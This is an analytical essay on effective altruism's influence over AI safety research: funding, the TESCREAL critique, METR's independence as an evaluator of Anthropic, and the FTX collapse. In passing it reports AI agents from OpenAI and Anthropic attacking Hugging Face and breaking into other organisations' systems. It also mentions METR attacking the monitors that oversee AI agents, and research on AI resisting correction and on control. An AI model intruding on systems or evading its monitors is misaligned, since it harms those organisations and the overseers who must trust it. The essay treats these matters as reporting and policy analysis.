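Silva and Oduro used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. The share about safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics. Of the safety papers, 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

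Silva and Oduro's definitions account for part of this contrast. Each paper could belong to only one category, and research on discrimination counted as ethics. Many of the ethics papers would also count as safety papers under the broad definition of AI safety that Harding and Kirk-Giannini discuss. But the definitions don't explain why 94% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements, or why so few described the people a failure might hurt. The figures suggest that safety researchers mostly study models, while ethics researchers study how the use of models affects people.

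### The TESCREAL critique and the replies

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offer a much more hostile explanation of what the field cares about. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these overlapping ideologies drive the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task, and that the outlook behind it comes from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They also argue that eugenicists' racism, sexism and other prejudices remain widespread among people building AGI. They say the resulting systems hurt marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the makers avoid responsibility.

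They recommend that researchers build systems for well-defined tasks, for which engineers can write safety rules. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the paper as an account of how AGI became a dominant goal, so the paper's main target is the effort to build AGI. Other critics, including Silva and Oduro, apply its argument to the AI safety field. They often add what Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument: attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from work on harms that people suffer now.

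Defenders of the field reply that the acronym TESCREAL mixes distinct ideas. Dismissing research because of where its ideas came from would also be a genetic fallacy, since nothing that eugenicists believed a century ago can change the result of a reward-hacking experiment. Even the narrow systems that Gebru and Torres prefer can meet a measured goal in the wrong way, so there is reason to study reward hacking under their proposal too.

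Another reply is that many people in AI safety want to slow the race to AGI. Roytburg and Miller note that both the safety and the ethics communities broadly supported the 2023 call for a moratorium. Silva and Oduro answer that fear of catastrophe has in practice encouraged people to try to build AGI first. The history of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic partly supports this claim. According to Delaney and colleagues, reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important motive in founding all three companies, and all three went on to build more powerful systems.

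The critique is also hard to test on any particular researcher. In a simplified guide to the paper, Globaia stresses that the critique concerns ideologies and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to those ideologies. That is a fair limit on the claim, but it means nobody can confirm or refute it by asking researchers what they believe. The critique is most useful as a reason to ask whose suffering counts as a catastrophe. It is little help in judging whether a given safety problem is real, and no help in judging whether an EA funder chose it.

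### Comparing what different funders support

If EA funders steer the agenda, we would expect researchers who depend on them to choose different topics from researchers who don't. Two surveys allow a rough comparison. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from a November 2023 search.

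| Source of research | Common topics | Rare or absent topics |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Human feedback (39%), mechanistic interpretability (24%), robustness (13%), safety evaluations (11%) | Simple demonstrations of misaligned AI (1%), interactions between AI systems (0%), controlling untrusted AI (0%) |
| Mostly academic, peer-reviewed papers | Noisy or unusual data, monitoring of AI systems | Undesirable behaviour, such as resisting correction |
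| EA-funded nonprofits, judged by examples | Controlling untrusted AI (Redwood), tests of what AI can do alone (METR) | No count |
| Government institutes, judged by examples | Dangerous capabilities, effects of the setting in which AI operates | No count |

The academic papers look the least like EA's agenda. The risk they addressed least often was undesirable behaviour. That category includes questions that have long interested rationalists, such as whether a system would accept correction or modify itself. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that much safety research extends ordinary engineering, such as control theory and reliability testing. But they searched for papers that contained words like "robust", which engineers use for many things that have little to do with EA's concerns. They also left out forum posts and most preprints. A different search would have made the field look much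 closer to EA.

Company research overlaps more with EA's interests, but the comparison is partly circular because Delaney and his co-authors consulted existing research lists when choosing their categories, including one from Open Philanthropy and the 2016 paper by Amodei, Christiano and others. The count also omits unpublished work, which companies may keep secret for commercial reasons.

The clearest difference is in control, the attempt to make AI systems less dangerous even if they are misaligned. The three companies had published no papers on it by July 2024, while Redwood, which relies heavily on Coefficient Giving, had made it a speciality. EA money seems to have supported the subject before the companies showed much public interest in it. Redwood's researchers may have had the idea and then persuaded Coefficient to pay, so this doesn't show that the funder chose the subject.

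Some government programmes include EA money, so they don't offer a fully independent comparison either. Silva and Oduro also say that government institutes, AI companies and nonprofits now decide which risks the field measures, chiefly weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

Calls for proposals would be better evidence than finished papers, because they record what a funder wanted before anyone applied. An investigator could compare the topics in a call with those in the applications and the grants. If half the applicants proposed work on present-day discrimination and none of them got a grant, the funder's preferences would be clear. If the applications already matched the call, applicants might have tailored their plans to it or agreed with it anyway.

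### Why overlap is ambiguous

EA-funded research may resemble other research because EA funders persuaded everyone else, because they followed researchers who were already moving in that direction, or because both groups responded to the same evidence. A funder may also try to avoid overlap. Delaney and his co-authors suggest that some subjects companies neglect, such as interactions between AI systems, may progress slowly without outside support. A funder that chose to fill such gaps would have a different agenda from the companies even if it agreed with them about what matters.

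Several explanations for the rise of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to translate the numbers inside a model into concepts people can understand, involve the influence of funders. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. The academic researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe have observed that funders need people to give grants to and students need advisers.

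But Delaney and his co-authors give other reasons researchers might choose the subject. Researchers can do useful work on it without the largest models, and the results are easy to publish. Some governments are also considering rules that would require companies to explain their systems' decisions. McLean's interviewees named mechanistic interpretability among the research directions that excited them most, although people often come to like the work they are paid to do. Hendrycks may be right, but his opinion is not enough to separate a funder's influence from these other causes.

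Companies can shape research as well. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an extensive review process, mostly concerned with the company's image, affected which projects people were willing to start. This is much like Jack Lewars's report, mentioned earlier, that organisations ask what Coefficient would think of a plan. Each account rests on one person's testimony. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, which makes Transformer's criticism of EA-funded research more credible but may give it a reason to be hard on companies.

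### How a change of priorities could settle it

The best time to look for a funder's influence is when its priorities change and other people's don't. Suppose a large EA funder suddenly favours one topic. An investigator could measure the share of papers on that topic before the change and two years after it, and compare the funder's grantees with similar researchers funded elsewhere.

| Invented example | Before | After, if the funder steers its grantees | After, if everyone changed their minds |
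|---|---|---|---|
| Share of grantees' papers on the topic | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Share of other researchers' papers on the topic | 15% | 18% | 35% |
| Extra increase among grantees | | 17 percentage points | 0 |

The grantees' share doubles in both cases, so an investigator who looked only at grantees could not tell the cases apart. In the first case, the grantees' share rises by 20 points and other researchers' share rises by only 3, so the funder is a plausible cause of the 17-point difference. In the second case, both groups' shares rise by 20 points, which fits a shared response to new evidence.

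The method can still mislead. A funder might pick organisations that were already changing course, so the investigator should check their earlier work. The investigator should also keep the original list of grantees, because dropping those that refused to change would exaggerate the effect. Researchers without a grant may take up a topic in the hope of getting one, which would make the funder look less influential than it is. Interviews could help, particularly if researchers described what they would study with unconditional funding.

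It also matters why the funder changed its mind. If it was responding to a new discovery, other researchers probably read about the discovery too, and may have changed topics for that reason rather than because of the funding. The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022 is a better test, because it had nothing to do with the merits of the research. If the fund's former grantees abandoned the topics it had favoured more often than similar groups did, the money had probably kept them working on those topics. But ChatGPT came out the same month and changed what many researchers wanted to study, and other EA donors may have replaced some of the lost grants, which makes the comparison less reliable.

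Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability, according to Transformer, and this could provide another test. If EA funders continue to support the subject and their grantees stay with it while researchers without EA funding leave, that would suggest the funders are influencing what their grantees study. If EA-funded researchers leave too, even though the grants are still available, shared judgement is the better explanation.

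### Which dimension matters most for the agenda

Ideas probably affect the field's overall agenda more than funding does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't need grants from Coefficient, yet their researchers work on several problems that effective altruists helped bring to attention. Those researchers would probably continue this work if EA money disappeared, because the problems also affect products. The evidence for the influence of EA ideas is moderately good. The 2016 list has identifiable authors with EA ties, and Ahmed and her co-authors describe how newcomers absorb the ideas, but no one has measured how different the agenda would be without those ideas.

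Funding probably matters most for research that neither companies nor universities would readily support, such as simple demonstrations of misaligned AI and, before companies took an interest, AI control. An EA funder may decide whether such work happens at all, even if it never tells researchers what to write. The direct evidence that funders steer researchers is weak, since it consists mostly of individual testimony and overlaps that could have several causes.

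Community norms are likely to matter most when there is little evidence, because people then rely on forecasts and on colleagues they trust. A critic who wants the field to study different problems therefore has reason to consider who assesses the risks as well as who funds the research. New donors who read the same forums and accept the same probabilities might fund mostly the same research.

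## Credibility and the dispute over METR

In September 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, became the main test case for the field's credibility. Dario Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators lasting access to its staff and systems, much as banks host government supervisors, and he named METR as an example. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Other critics claimed that METR's income depends on Anthropic's share price. These criticisms raise several issues, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

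### Independence in fact and in appearance

Auditors check a company's accounts for investors who can't check them themselves, so the profession has had to define independence carefully. It distinguishes independence in fact, which means judging without bias, from independence in appearance, which means having no relationships that would make a reasonable, well-informed outsider doubt that judgement. An auditor who owns shares in a client may assess it fairly, but the rules forbid the shareholding anyway because nobody else can tell whether the auditor is biased.

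An evaluator can be independent without appearing so, or the reverse. Someone with friends at a company may still criticize it harshly, while someone with no visible ties may go easy on it because she hopes to work there. The international code of ethics for accountants lists five threats to independence, and METR faces some version of each.

| Threat | What it means | Possible example at METR |
|---|---|---|
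| Self-interest | The reviewer gains from a particular result | Free use of the companies' models |
| Self-review | The reviewer checks their own earlier work | METR helped to develop the kind of safety policy it may now check |
| Advocacy | The reviewer promotes a cause that the result could help | METR advises governments on AI policy |
| Familiarity | The reviewer is close to the people under review | Friendships and shared offices |
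| Intimidation | The client can punish an unwelcome finding | A company can end METR's access |

No law applies these categories to METR, but they show that little of the problem is specific to EA. An evaluator with no ties to the movement could still have friends at Anthropic, use the company's models for free and lose access after a harsh report.

### METR's origin and staff

Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed METR in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* It began as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded and Coefficient Giving funded. The team became a separate nonprofit in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. Christiano became an Anthropic trustee the same year. METR fails the standard of origin because its founding network and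 early funding were both linked to EA.

METR set out mainly to develop tests that governments, companies or other evaluators could use, not to be an inspector. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an earlier statement reposted on the EA Forum, describes its work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots that should not be called audits. METR added that it wanted formal agreements guaranteeing access but had none. Close relations with AI companies help a research group that lacks guaranteed access, but they became a liability once Amodei compared METR's role to that of a bank supervisor.

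METR has disclosed some of these relations itself. In a report that Gyges quotes, it acknowledges that some staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works at Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks this understates the problem. He points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, as would one whose managers had such a history with the client's managers.

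According to Gyges, several prominent METR employees also held prominent roles at Coefficient Giving. METR thanked Holden Karnofsky, Coefficient's former chief executive, in some of its early work, and Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. These personnel ties connect METR to EA, while the friendships at Constellation connect it to AI companies, though some friends in Berkeley may connect it to both. None of these ties gives anyone the power to direct METR, but they are enough for it to fail the standard of ties.

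Six METR employees now also have office space at Anthropic, which could bring the two staffs closer. Accounting rules limit this kind of familiarity by requiring the partner who leads an audit to hand over to someone else after a few years. METR could rotate its people too, but with only 25 technical staff listed on its website, it would soon run out of replacements.

### METR's donors

METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* puts the grant at about $17 million. It was part of $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the policy institute RAND to test AI systems for dangerous abilities. None of the Audacious Project's named backers, who include the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, is on the lists of EA funders used earlier.

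METR's current supporters are more mixed. METR names the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, people from the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute, none of which is on any of the three lists. It also names funds run by Longview Philanthropy, which is on the middle list, and the Astralis Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which are on the broad one. It does not name Coefficient Giving. METR gives no amounts, so an outsider can't tell whether donors with EA ties supply a tenth of its income or most of it.

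In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, more than four times its grant from 2024. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubled this to get an annual rate of $142 million. That is probably too high, because donors often commit money for several years and METR may not keep raising it this quickly.

Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. If the $71 million includes this money, it makes up 14% of the total. He suspects that the programme's terms left few possible recipients besides METR and calls the arrangement "a shell game", but admits that he can't prove that anyone intended the money for METR. Intent matters less for measuring funding than for judging anyone's honesty, because the earlier rule attributes each dollar to the donor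 who first gave it, and the $10 million is therefore Coefficient's either way.

### Free models, donations and the conflict policy

METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but it accepts free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. METR says several companies give it free access for general research as well as for particular evaluations. Gyges replies that tokens are the companies' main product and that METR's are worth millions of dollars. He doesn't suspect METR of reselling them, but thinks an organisation that accepts them can't call itself independent.

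The free tokens matter less than the access. With $71 million in commitments, METR could probably buy a good deal of computing at the normal price. But it can't buy access to unreleased models or a company's internal records, and much of its most valuable work needs one or the other. A company that wanted to pressure METR could therefore do more by withholding access than by charging for tokens.

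METR has become stricter about donations from company employees. In the same EA Forum post, it was open to gifts from them if the donors were not senior decision-makers and the gifts stayed below half of its funding. It gave this openness as an example of its own conflicting incentives. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", and its page on the donation site Every.org repeats the ban. METR adopted the ban before the September dispute, so it wasn't a response to the critics.

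The new rule is an improvement, since the old limit would have allowed AI company employees as a group to become METR's largest source of money. But it covers employees but not investors. Dustin Moskovitz does not work at Anthropic, so the ban would not stop METR from accepting money from his foundation, regardless of what shares the foundation owns.

In its conflict-of-interest policy, METR promises to reduce conflicts where possible and to disclose the rest in its assessments of companies. According to Protos, METR also states in the policy that it has never taken payment for an assessment that identifies a company, and that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". Evidence could disprove the claim about payment, but the statement about funders is only an aim because it sets no limit on how much one donor may give.

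### The claim about Anthropic's share price

On 14 September 2026 Bass (2026), a Substack author, published on X what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. He argued that Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares into his foundation, Good Ventures, which is by far the biggest funder of the organisations around METR. If the shares fell, he said, METR's backers would have less to give, so harming Anthropic would put METR's own funding at risk. Bass concluded that "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll" and called for a congressional investigation. The post drew nearly 5 million views. Protos reported the claim without vouching for it, but gathered much of the evidence needed to check it.

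| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna put Anthropic shares into a nonprofit | Forbes reported it and Moskovitz confirms it | Documented |
| The nonprofit is Good Ventures | Moskovitz says "our foundation", but Good Ventures' tax filing doesn't name Anthropic | Likely |
| The shares are worth more than $7 billion | Forbes' highest estimate of the stake, at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation | Upper limit |
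| They are most of Good Ventures' portfolio | Bass's assertion | Doubtful |
| Good Ventures pays for most of Coefficient's grants | Coefficient's own account | Documented |
| Coefficient pays METR | $10 million through RAND, according to Gyges | Indirect |
| METR's income depends on the share price | None | Missing |

The tax filing doesn't show whether the second link exists. It lists hundreds of public stocks individually but groups private investments under general headings, so Anthropic would not appear by name even if Good Ventures held the shares.

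The value of the shares is uncertain because outsiders don't know how many there are. Forbes put the stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. By November 2025, Forbes had also estimated the stake at $500 million. That is 0.8% of $62.5 billion, about what investors thought Anthropic was worth in March 2025, but only 0.27% of the $183 billion they valued it at by September 2025. A 0.27% stake would have been worth about $2.6 billion in May 2026.

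Even at the higher value, the Anthropic shares probably make up less than half of the foundation's portfolio. Good Ventures reported $10.1 billion in assets in its latest available filing, which almost certainly predates the May valuation. If that total excluded the shares, adding them at $7.7 billion would make them 43% of the new total. If it included them at $500 million, raising their value to $7.7 billion would make them 45%. At the lower value of $2.6 billion, they would be about a fifth. These figures are rough because the foundation's other investments will also have changed in value.

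The largest gap is between Coefficient and METR. Suppose Anthropic's shares made up 45% of Good Ventures' assets and became worthless, and the foundation cut every grant in proportion. If METR got 14% of its money from Good Ventures, it would lose about 6% of its income. To lose a quarter, it would have to get more than half of its money from Good Ventures. The share might be higher than 14%, because Longview advises many donors and Moskovitz became a donor to SFF in 2026, but nothing published suggests that it is anywhere near half.

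Moskovitz replied that the shares are "entirely in our foundation" and bring him no personal benefit. That answers a suspicion that he wants to enrich himself, but Bass's argument requires only that the foundation can give more when the shares rise. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, wrote that the shares did not literally go to Coefficient. That is correct, but the grants Coefficient recommends depend on how much Good Ventures has to spend. METR's best answer is its rule against company money, which does make "payroll" inaccurate. Publishing how much each donor gives would answer much more of the argument.

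Bass also claims that Coefficient creates demand for METR by funding alarming journalism. His main example is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places articles in several well-known publications. Coefficient's public records show two grants to Tarbell totaling $3.7 million, and Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient had supplied most of its funding as of 2025. Tarbell says that donors have no control over its reporting.

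This part of the theory is hard to test, because Bass can say that METR is protecting the share price if it calls Anthropic's models safe, and spreading the fear that makes Anthropic look important if it calls them dangerous. Since the theory fits every possible finding, it gives no reason to believe or disbelieve any particular one. The shares are still a fair reason to question METR's appearance of independence, since a large donor to the field has an interest in a company that METR judges, but they do not show that METR has ever softened a finding.

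### Staffing and access that Anthropic can withdraw

Gyges makes two objections that would apply even if METR had no ties to anyone. The first is that METR is too small. METR told the press it has about 35 employees, and he doubts that more than a few of them directly evaluate models. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, or roughly 880 for each of the six embedded evaluators. He thinks METR couldn't even record what Anthropic does, let alone restrain it.

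Business Standard reports that Barnes was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money METR had raised. METR competes for researchers with AI companies, whose pay it has called "skyrocketing", and it may later have to assess the people it loses to those companies.

A small team can still find serious faults. In March 2026 a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Financial auditors also check only a sample of invoices. But finding some faults in three weeks doesn't show that few remain, and it takes far more checking to show that a company always follows its safety rules than to show that it broke them once.

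Gyges also objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Anthropic can decline to invite METR back, an option a bank doesn't have with its regulator. He would have preferred a contract giving a professional auditor powers it could enforce in court. The arrangement that Protos reported in September was to last eight weeks, so METR depends on Anthropic's goodwill for anything longer.

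A month after Gyges wrote, Anthropic published terms that address part of this. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six METR employees can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, apart from customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their findings. METR may dispute a redaction in public without revealing what it covers, which lets it warn readers that the company is hiding something relevant to a risk.

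CNA also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as talks went on. METR had asked for private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about the limits of its access. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

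Replacing METR with an organisation outside EA wouldn't solve the problem of access. The consulting firm Accenture is also an embedded evaluator at Anthropic, and though nothing suggests it has EA ties, it has to leave if Anthropic asks, just as METR does. Anthropic also pays for Accenture's work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since their partnership of December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* likewise says that an independent evaluator must not, for example, own shares in the developer or take its money. Accenture doesn't meet these financial standards, while METR does fairly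 well on them, but Accenture probably has fewer friendships with people at Anthropic.

### How METR has treated Anthropic

METR's published work gives some evidence about its independence in fact. The most useful example is its review of a report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May 2026, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

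Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. It cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating all of it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report.

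But METR agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating a major field. A fairer reading of this is that METR judged the quality of the argument separately from the truth of its conclusion, as a good reviewer should, though Gyges's readers might see a friendly evaluator rescuing a weak argument, and METR was relying partly on its own work. METR also updated its review in response to changes Anthropic planned to make, but told readers to rely on the original, which was more embarrassing for the company.

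One critical review can't settle whether METR is independent. A biased evaluator might criticise a survey to look independent while protecting the conclusion that the company needs. Stronger evidence would be a case in which METR said a model was unsafe to release and Anthropic lost money by waiting. Comparing METR's treatment of Anthropic with its treatment of competitors would also help, and that comparison could start with METR's list of publications since October 2025.

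| METR's work, October 2025 to early November 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of a company's own risk reports or methods | 5 | 1 |
| Summaries of tests before a model's release | 1 | 1 |
| Attacks on systems for monitoring AI agents | 1 | 1 |

METR has given Anthropic at least as much attention as OpenAI, though that doesn't tell us how strict it was. It found vulnerabilities in both companies' monitoring. It has also investigated the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on the AI platform Hugging Face, and it is now investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems. If outside experts judged the two investigations equally thorough, that would be good evidence that METR is independent in practice. If METR proved gentler with Anthropic, its social ties would become a much more serious concern.

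### What officials object to

The Trump administration's complaint concerns EA's ideas more than METR's finances. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon, of using EA's "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, called EA's ideology "dangerous". Nolan and Forlini see the attacks as an attempt to discredit worries about AI before those worries lead to laws. They say the administration fears losing ground to China and damaging a stock market that AI companies have lifted.

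Changing donors or offices would be unlikely to satisfy these critics, because they would still object to an evaluator that warned of losing control of AI, even if its accounts were flawless. An official who wants no new regulation also has a reason to prefer that evaluators look compromised, just as Anthropic has a reason to prefer that they look independent.

Other officials seem to judge METR differently. On 30 September, about two weeks after the Defense Department posted its slogan against EA, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face attack. METR belongs to a consortium run by the American standards agency, receives money from Britain's AI Security Institute and has a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. These bodies know about METR's background and work with it anyway, presumably because few others have its expertise.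 Their support gives METR sources of money and standing that no EA donor controls.

### What researchers can check

Machine learning researchers have less need to trust METR, because they can examine some of its methods. Its best-known finding is that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubled about every seven months over six years. A sceptic can ask how METR chose the tasks and how sensitive the trend is to its assumptions. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes work on the second question. A researcher who thinks the trend is wrong can try to show it without mentioning EA.

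Researchers' trust in METR matters more when the evidence is secret. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material for its review of the February risk report, so other researchers can judge METR's reasoning but not all the evidence behind it. The experts CNA mentions worried mainly that companies choose their own evaluators, and the open letter was about business relationships. Both concerns are about independence from AI companies, but they come from a few people close to the evaluation business and don't show what the average machine learning researcher thinks.

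### What the public thinks

There is little evidence on whether EA ties affect public trust. A Politico poll found that 63% of Americans believe AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Nolan and Forlini say that opposition to AI seems to have grown since the administration began its online campaign against EA in September. If it has, the campaign is failing to make people less worried about AI. The poll does not show that the campaign caused the growth. It also does not show what people think of organisations with EA ties, since someone can fear AI and still distrust effective altruists.

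An experiment could measure how METR's EA ties affect trust in its findings, but nobody seems to have published one. Researchers could show the same METR finding to three randomly chosen groups of 1,000 people. The first group would read only the finding. The second would also learn that some of METR's donors and staff have EA ties, and the third would learn instead that the company under review had paid the evaluator. If 50% of the first group and 45% of the second trusted the finding, the gap would be a little over twice its standard error of 2.2 points, just large enough to take seriously.

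The answers would probably depend on how the researchers described EA. "A movement that gives money to effective charities" and "an ideology that officials call dangerous" could produce opposite results, and many respondents won't have heard of EA at all. Comparing EA ties with company payment would therefore be more informative than looking at EA ties alone. If company payment damaged trust much more, METR would be right to worry more about its free tokens than about its EA donors.

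### Dropping the label and disclosing ties

Organisations with EA ties might hope to avoid these attacks by not calling themselves EA, and this can be honest. METR's staff don't become part of the movement just because some of their donors belong to it. An organisation that calls itself part of EA also invites people to assume that it shares all the movement's opinions, and a new employee who cares only about testing software shouldn't have to defend longtermism.

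An organization that distances itself from EA hurts its credibility when it implies that it has no ties to the movement. After Anthropic's leaders played down their connection to EA, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the EA Forum, listed their public connections. Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and he wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog. These details are harmless in themselves, but they became embarrassing because the company had given people a reason to search for them. Readers who felt misled about a pledge may wonder what else the company hasn't told them.

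A more careful statement would separate how an evaluator identifies itself from its connections to EA. The evaluator could say that it doesn't consider itself part of EA, then disclose what share of its income comes from donors with EA ties and how many of its senior staff once worked for EA funders. Critics would still object, but they could no longer claim to have uncovered those facts.

Disclosure lets readers decide how much to discount a finding, but it doesn't make the evaluator less biased, and most readers don't know how much a shared office should count against a finding. Disclosure can also hurt the evaluator at first. Gyges opened his case against METR with METR's own statement about its friendships, though he praised METR for making it. An evaluator that had kept quiet would have been harder to criticise at first, but the discovery would have done more harm later.

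METR could disclose more, including each donor's share of its funding, the original source of money it receives through RAND or pooled funds, the value of its free tokens, and, in each report, which staff had recused themselves because of personal ties. Gyges suggests that METR pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. The firm would have no social ties to Constellation, so skeptical readers would have more reason to trust its report than METR's own statements.

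## Whether the field could survive losing its backers

Even an evaluator that everyone trusts will close if nobody pays its staff, so it also matters whether the AI safety field could survive without its current backers. In November 2022, one of the largest EA donors collapsed within days, which gives some evidence of what would happen if others left.

### Removing one support at a time

A simple test of the field's resilience is to imagine it losing one funder, one source of recruits or one shared reputation, then trace which projects would stop, shrink or find a replacement.

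Suppose an organisation spends $6 million a year and one donor pays 60% of it. If the donor leaves, the organisation is short by $300,000 a month, and reserves of $1.8 million would cover the shortfall for six months. If finding a new donor takes nine months, the organisation has to cut $900,000 from its spending. If the first donor gave three months' notice, the organisation would not have to cut anything.

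Losing a source of recruits does damage more slowly. Imagine an organisation with 100 staff, a fifth of whom leave each year. It normally hires 20 people a year, half of them through EA careers advice and training. If those 10 recruits stop coming, it will have 90 staff after one year and 66 after five, so it has time to look for recruits elsewhere.

A shared reputation is harder to replace. A scandal can put off donors, recruits and officials all at once, and an organisation that had no part in it can't repair the damage alone.

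### What the Future Fund left unpaid

Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund launched in February 2022 and planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year. EA Forum's *Future Fund* reports that it made about $100 million in grants, while PYMNTS's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding* reports $132 million across 262 grants.

*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that about $32 million went to AI safety between February and August. The New York Times, cited in *How FTX's collapse impacts AI*, found that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organisations, but $500 million of that was its investment in Anthropic. The other groups shared about $30 million, averaging a little over $400,000 each.

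The people who ran the fund, including William MacAskill, resigned on 10 November (Fortune, 2022). In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

How badly this hurt a grantee depended partly on whether and when the grant had been paid. Those still waiting for promised money were unlikely to get it, and many who had received grants after 11 August had to give them back. Some grantees tried to repay the money without waiting to be ordered to, according to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute.

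The fund's earlier AI safety grants included $5 million to Ought, which was building a research tool called Elicit, and $1.5 million to Lionel Levine at Cornell University for alignment theory. AI Impacts received $250,000 for a survey about when AI would exceed human performance. Losing their next grant was probably a greater threat to these recipients than having to repay earlier ones. Individuals were more exposed than organisations because they rarely have reserves, and PYMNTS reported that some researchers had to abandon their doctorates.

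### Who stepped in, and how fast

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but after the collapse it paused most new grants for AI risk, biosecurity and longtermist community building. Karnofsky's *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (2022) explained that the many projects left without FTX funding would now compete for Open Philanthropy's money, so it had to decide how much more selective to be. Open Philanthropy still honoured existing commitments and offered money where a funding gap would badly disrupt its core grantees' work.

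Open Philanthropy also invited grantees stranded by the collapse to apply for help. Its staff aimed to answer within six weeks, or sooner in urgent cases, but warned that they might turn down a sizeable share of applications (*Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*). Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* lists this programme among the year's grantmaking but doesn't give its total, so it is unclear how much of the gap it filled.

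Open Philanthropy's pause on most new longtermist grants ended after about six weeks. To set a new standard for funding, staff ranked nearly all of its longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX funders. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, estimated that about 55% of Open Philanthropy's own grants, by value, would have met the new standard. He stressed that the rest had not been bad grants. An organisation that had never taken money from FTX could therefore lose its funding because FTX had failed.

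Grant totals show roughly how much money other donors replaced. The table combines 2022 figures from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, the 2023 figures given earlier, and 2024 figures from a later edition of the overview.

| AI safety grants, $ million | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 73 | 46 | 64 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 7 | 30 | 13 |
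| FTX Future Fund | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **112** | **76** | **77** |

SFF acted quickly, giving about $13 million to AI safety in its first funding round of 2023, nearly twice its total for 2022. The recipients included Ought and the team that became METR. But Open Philanthropy's grants fell, so the two surviving funders together gave slightly less in 2023 than in 2022.

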